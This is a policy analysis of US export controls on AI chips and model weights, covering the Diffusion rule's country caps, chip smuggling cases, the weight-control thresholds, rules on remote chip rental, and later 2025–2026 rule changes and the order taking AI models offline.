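Anthropic and Microsoft viewed exports of electrical equipment very differently. Microsoft described generators built in Indiana for its Polish data centres as a benefit to American workers, but by Anthropic's reasoning, each of those generators meant one fewer for a data centre in the United States.

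Anthropic, an American AI developer, had a commercial interest in the caps. It said that the limited supply of computing power was holding back American developers. Limits on foreign buyers would probably have left more chips for Anthropic and made it harder for foreign competitors to catch up.

### Small orders and smuggling

Anthropic wanted BIS to reduce the small-order exception, which allowed purchases of up to about $40 million without review. It did not propose a new limit, but suggested that the committee of four government departments that approves validated end users choose one. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a blog post published the day after its filing, explains the risk that smugglers could make several purchases just under the limit.

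The rule made this harder than the post suggested. The limit applied to a buyer's total for the year, and BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so splitting an order among subsidiaries would not have helped. Sales through distributors did not qualify either. A smuggler would have needed several companies with seemingly unrelated owners. That is still a realistic threat, because smugglers often use front companies to get chips. Ten front companies, each buying the maximum every year from 2025 to 2027, could have obtained slightly more computing power than the cap allowed for a whole country.

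Oracle, by contrast, complained that the exception allowed too few chips. In a post of 5 January 2025, Glueck called it "essentially a null set". But he was writing about a leaked draft, in which he understood all small orders in a country to share one limit, whereas the published rule gave each buyer its own limit.

Anthropic's evidence of smuggling varied in quality. Its strongest case was the alleged $390 million Singapore scheme to supply DeepSeek. It also cited reporting that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million. Another case involved 53,000 chips that went to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. Anthropic valued these at $12 million, or about $226 each. That is roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they were probably not the kind of chip the Diffusion rule was meant to control.

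The smuggling examples in Anthropic's filing included processors hidden in prosthetic baby bumps and graphics chips packed with live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 2 May that an Nvidia spokesperson had dismissed these as "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic stood by its filing.

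The baby-bump story came from a 2022 news report about a woman carrying more than 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers, so it had little to do with AI chips. The lobster story did involve Nvidia graphics chips. Nvidia's reply, as Nolan quoted it, did not address the much larger Singapore case.

Two research groups also described smuggling as a serious problem. FDD wrote that Chinese firms had used front companies to obtain servers containing hundreds of thousands of advanced chips meant for Nvidia's authorised customers in the region. It wanted BIS to prioritise countries that screened foreign investment, matched American export controls and protected university research, and to tighten controls where the risk of diversion was higher. It did not recommend a particular cap.

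The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued that export controls had worked but poor enforcement had weakened them. It recommended strict import limits for any country, including allies, that failed to uphold American controls. It also supported location verification, technology that lets a chip's seller or a regulator check where the chip is. Verification would address diversion more directly than a national cap, which limits how many chips enter a country but doesn't show whether they stay there.

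Later cases supported the concern about smuggling. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He repeated the claim that November. In a letter to Nvidia, Senator Warren contrasted his statements with a series of Justice Department cases (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). One involved exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In another, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $510 million worth of servers to China. A third involved shipments through Malaysia and Thailand.

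Charges do not prove smuggling, and the dollar values do not show what share of the total trade was smuggled. Warren also cited Culper Research's estimate that China drove more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in its 2026 financial year, but Culper is a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Even without that estimate, the cases make Huang's claim that there is no evidence hard to accept.

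### Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia all predicted that the caps would send customers to China. The association cited news reports about Alibaba's cloud business expanding abroad and Huawei opening a data centre in Egypt. Microsoft compared the situation to China's rapid rise in 5G telecommunications. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that Huawei was quickly expanding its efforts to build AI data centres in other countries. This evidence shows that Chinese companies wanted foreign customers, but not how many AI chips they could supply.

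Anthropic argued that Huawei's chips were not good enough and that Chinese software was also far behind. By its figures, a buyer would need about 3.2 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match the computing power of one Nvidia GB200, and they would use twice as much electricity. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of the earlier 910B chips came out of production free of defects.

Some buyers could accept that. Glueck argued that customers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and a Gulf state with cheap energy might accept the higher electricity bill. Sales would then depend on how many chips Huawei could spare. According to IAPS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reportedly made enough dies for Huawei to build a million 910Cs, despite sanctions. By Anthropic's performance figures, those chips would total about 12.5 billion TPP, or nearly 16 times the cap for one country. But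 Huawei could not count on getting more dies this way, and it also had customers in China who were short of computing power.

No known public figures show how many AI chips Huawei exported in 2025 or 2026, but the smuggling cases offer indirect evidence. Buyers in China had the easiest access to Huawei's chips, yet some allegedly broke the law to get Nvidia's, which suggests that Huawei did not have large numbers of equally attractive chips to sell abroad. This is not proof, because Chinese buyers may have preferred Nvidia's software, and Huawei could have chosen to supply foreign governments before meeting demand at home.

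BIS never applied the caps, so no country had to choose between accepting them and buying Chinese chips. On the available evidence, a large-scale switch to Chinese chips between 2025 and 2027 seems unlikely. The companies' argument is stronger over a longer period, because countries plan data centres years ahead. Glueck warned that foreign demand would give Chinese chipmakers money that Beijing would otherwise have to provide. Customers could also adopt Chinese cloud services or freely available models such as DeepSeek's without buying many Chinese chips.

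American policy later moved towards allowing direct sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. According to Pillsbury, a BIS rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case approval of chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H100 is also below that limit, so BIS would now consider sales to China of chips whose numbers the Diffusion rule would have capped in Poland.

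### The 2026 draft

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered bringing back worldwide licensing in a different form. A draft would have required American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The conditions would have depended on the size of the purchase. A Fudan University analysis of the leaked details described a first level, for purchases of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, that appeared to offer smaller companies a limited exemption.

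Under the draft rule, foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the United States. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, foreign countries might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, according to a Reuters report carried in EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

These thresholds were higher than the Diffusion rule's. If a GB300 is at least as powerful as a GB200, 1,000 of them have at least 40 million TPP, about one and a half times the old small-order limit. An order of 200,000 would have been at least ten times the old country cap. Under the draft, a country could have obtained far more chips than that cap allowed, but the US government could have asked for something in return.

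Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that, according to an administration official, it had only ever been a draft and discussions of it were preliminary. The rule BIS issued in November contains no country caps. According to Morrison Foerster, it does set a threshold of 12 million TPP, about 760 H100-equivalents, above which exporters need a licence to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies.

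## Controls on model weights and remote use of chips

The caps limited the chips a country could import, but a foreign company could get a powerful model without importing any. It could obtain the weights of a model trained elsewhere or rent chips in another country over the internet. BIS required a licence for the weights and placed narrower restrictions on remote use. Most commenters wrote far more about chip exports than about either, although remote use became the main subject of the rule that replaced the framework in November 2026.

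### How the weight control worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule's control on model weights on the grounds that weights are hard to produce. A rival can often reconstruct a model's design and code, but producing the weights takes months of training on thousands of chips. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon, for example.

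The control covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 8,000 years to perform that many operations, and the 50,000 H100s that a Tier 2 country could import under its cap would take about two months. BIS counted fine-tuning and other later training towards the total, but not the collection and curation of training data.

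BIS exempted published weights, and in January 2025 it knew of no published model above the threshold. Users could also train a published model further without bringing it under the control, as long as they added no more than 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

The threshold for closed models could rise as published ones improved. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3×10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold would rise to that number. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. But the exemption depended on the number of operations, so a developer with unusually efficient methods could train a closed model better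 than any published one and still stay below the threshold.

Companies based in Tier 1 could receive controlled weights without a licence anywhere outside Tier 3 if they took certain security measures. Companies based elsewhere needed a licence, even to receive weights at an office in a Tier 1 country. BIS would presume denial unless the weights were going to a Tier 1 country.

The control also applied to weights trained abroad on chips covered by US export rules, including Nvidia's advanced chips. An Indian company that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in India would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

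### An American model in a Polish data centre

An American company that had trained a closed model with 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations would have needed a licence or an exception to copy the weights to Warsaw and run the model there. The model would have been above the threshold, and in early 2025 no published model was good enough to exempt it.

If the company ran the Polish data centre itself, it qualified for the exception, because it was based in Tier 1 and Poland was outside Tier 3. It had to secure the weights but did not have to apply for a licence. To give a copy to a Polish company to run on that company's own servers, it needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused.

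The rule placed no new restrictions on online access, so a Polish bank could still use an advanced closed model over the internet, whether the servers were in Warsaw or Virginia. In Tier 2 countries, the control on model weights mainly affected local companies that wanted their own copy of such a model.

### Lost customers and lost data

Matt Mittelsteadt argued in the Cato Institute comment that American developers depend on worldwide use of their models for usage data and revenue. They need the data for research and training, and the revenue to repay investors, who had pledged $1 trillion for AI over four years. He concluded that any limit on the spread of models would reduce both.

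Both needs are real, but the weight control would have affected them less than Mittelsteadt's argument implies. Developers could still have sold online access in Tier 2 countries and collected usage data there. They would have lost sales to customers that insisted on their own copy of a model, such as a government that did not want its data on an American company's servers, but those customers would probably have kept their usage data private anyway. Developers would therefore have lost mainly revenue, and Mittelsteadt's comment does not estimate how much those sales were worth.

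In a letter of 20 March, the technology trade association TechNet (2025) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to remove the distinction between open and closed models, but did not explain how. BIS could have done so by lifting the controls on closed weights or by extending them to published weights, which would have had opposite effects on security. TechNet favours lighter rules in the rest of the letter, so it probably meant the first option.

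TechNet also preferred clear security standards to "arbitrary computing power thresholds" for access to American technology. Applying such standards to weights would have helped the Polish company in the example. Under the Diffusion rule, the company could not qualify for the exception even if it protected the weights as well as an American company would.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the most obvious stake in the control on model weights, wrote little about it. OpenAI's submission to the White House referred to weight controls, "if any", that would balance protecting models with deploying them. Anthropic supported restrictions on "certain model weights" but devoted most of its filing to chips. Both companies sell their models mainly as online services, which the rule did not restrict, so the control would have had little effect on them.

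### Do training operations measure capability?

BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a given model design, more computing power produces a better model. But designs and training methods keep improving, and BIS noted that developers of closed models had found ways to get more capability from the same computing power. It promised to consider better measures as they became available.

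The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, supported the framework in general but told BIS to account for algorithmic progress when setting and updating the rules. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly dangerous models.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided an early example when it reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion of the model's parameters at a time. That works out to about 3×10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 was competitive with leading closed models of 2024. DeepSeek then built its R1 reasoning model on V3, and the release of R1 in January 2025 led to what Mittelsteadt called the "DeepSeek moment". Computing power still matters, since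 a developer with equally good methods and more chips could train a better model. But DeepSeek's results suggest that BIS would have had to lower the threshold over time to keep covering the same capabilities, and the rule only provided for raising it.

MIRI also questioned the focus on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, over other uses of computing power. BIS counted later training too, but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions, although a model can often solve harder problems when it has more time. A developer can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. If that counted as collecting data, the small model could gain much of the large one's ability and stay below the threshold.

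MIRI also cared about export controls because governments might need to coordinate a pause in dangerous AI development. The Diffusion rule would have helped with part of this. BIS wanted worldwide licensing partly to see where advanced chips were and who used them, and a government would need such records to check that a pause was holding. Secure weights would matter too, because a stolen copy would let someone else continue the work. But the rule did not limit training within the United States, where much of the most advanced development took place. BIS meant to keep Tier 2 data centres about a year behind the leading clusters, whereas a pause would also have to stop dangerous development at the leading clusters.

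### The exemption for published weights

The exemption for published weights created an odd incentive, because a developer that needed a licence to give its weights to a Tier 2 customer could avoid the requirement by publishing them. BIS worried about what a terrorist group could do with stolen weights, but the same group could download published ones. MIRI suggested changing how the rule defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones.

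Few American developers would have published a leading model just to avoid a licence, because doing so would have ended their exclusive right to sell it. The incentive to publish was stronger for companies in Tier 2. The Indian developer in the earlier example could not use the exception, so publishing would have been its easiest way to supply customers abroad.

BIS defended the exemption by arguing that published weights were, for now, more useful than dangerous, citing small research groups that study AI safety and small companies that build translation tools. It also judged that the best published models were weaker than the best closed ones, and promised to keep watching the risks. The defence depends on that gap, because once a published model matches the best closed models, controlling closed weights no longer keeps the capability from anyone. BIS implicitly recognised this by using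 a moving threshold.

Technology companies still opposed controls on published weights in 2026. Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open weights, dated 24 July. Nvidia and Amazon were among the 235 companies and organisations that signed it, and OpenAI signed later. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can also be breached or misused. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limits.

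### Renting chips abroad

Chips rented remotely stay where they are, so rules about shipping chips do not obviously apply to them. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described this as a loophole for Chinese companies and gave the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling them remote access to American chips.

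The Diffusion rule addressed only large rentals. A Tier 1 company that bought chips without a licence had to promise not to rent any company based outside Tier 1 enough computing power to train a controlled model, unless BIS agreed. BIS also warned cloud companies that they could be helping to break the law if they trained such a model for a customer based outside Tier 1. BIS expected them to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

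The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that chip sellers cannot control remote use. Once a seller delivers the chips, the data centre decides who may log in. The rule partly reflected this by requiring the promise about remote use to come from the buyer, though the seller had to collect it and send it to BIS. Anthropic wanted agreements with foreign governments to cover remote use as well as smuggling. Unlike a chip seller, a government can inspect data centres on its own territory, but it may not want to drive away the data centres' customers.

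The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China, gave sellers more responsibility in return. Exporters had to confirm that no banned user would gain access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. A seller can refuse to deliver until it has a list of users, but the association's objection still applies once the chips are installed.

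The November 2026 rule went further. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new term for AI. A threshold of 12 million TPP applies to supplying data centres that rent computing power to companies from China or another Tier 3 country. Morrison Foerster noted that this threshold covers linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading customers across them.

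A data centre that starts such a service later needs a licence too, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already provide one have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The new rule covers much smaller rentals than the Diffusion rule did. At 40% of peak speed, H100s totaling 12 million TPP would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which is consistent with MIRI's point about other workloads. But the remote-access control applies to far fewer customers, and a Polish or Indian company can rent any number of chips.

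Anthropic came closest to anticipating this rule, though its proposal relied more on governments. BIS regulates exporters and data centres directly, and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing. The rule partly meets the chip association's objection by making data-centre operators responsible for later changes in use. TechNet had also asked BIS to close loopholes, but it preferred rules based on countries to rules based on how buyers use the chips, such as the remote-access control.

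The UAE is an example of an agreement with a government. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, citing the country's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. The announcement mentioned matching investments in American AI infrastructure but did not mention remote access.

### Export controls on AI models in 2026

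The Diffusion rule did not restrict online use of models, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. According to *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026), the Commerce Department relied on export-control law and cited a cybersecurity risk. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. By 9 July, Fable 5 was back online and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to the public.

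Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Nolan that the government was right to act on an urgent risk, but that an export control was the only tool it had. He said officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and used the export control after the company refused. Legal experts doubted that the order would have survived a court challenge, because export controls were not designed for models that people use online.

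Officials acted on information about a specific danger, which is more relevant than the number of operations used to train a model. But developers could estimate in advance whether a model would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the government published no standard for which models it would restrict in 2026. Smith said businesses can't plan without rules.

No known comment on the Diffusion rule predicted that Commerce would use export controls to take a model offline. Mittelsteadt's warning about lost use and revenue fits the June order better than the rule he was writing about, because the order cut off paying customers everywhere. Microsoft had warned in 2025 that chip caps would make foreign customers doubt their future supply. Smith now raised the same concern about AI services, which he thought people would not buy unless they were confident that access would continue.
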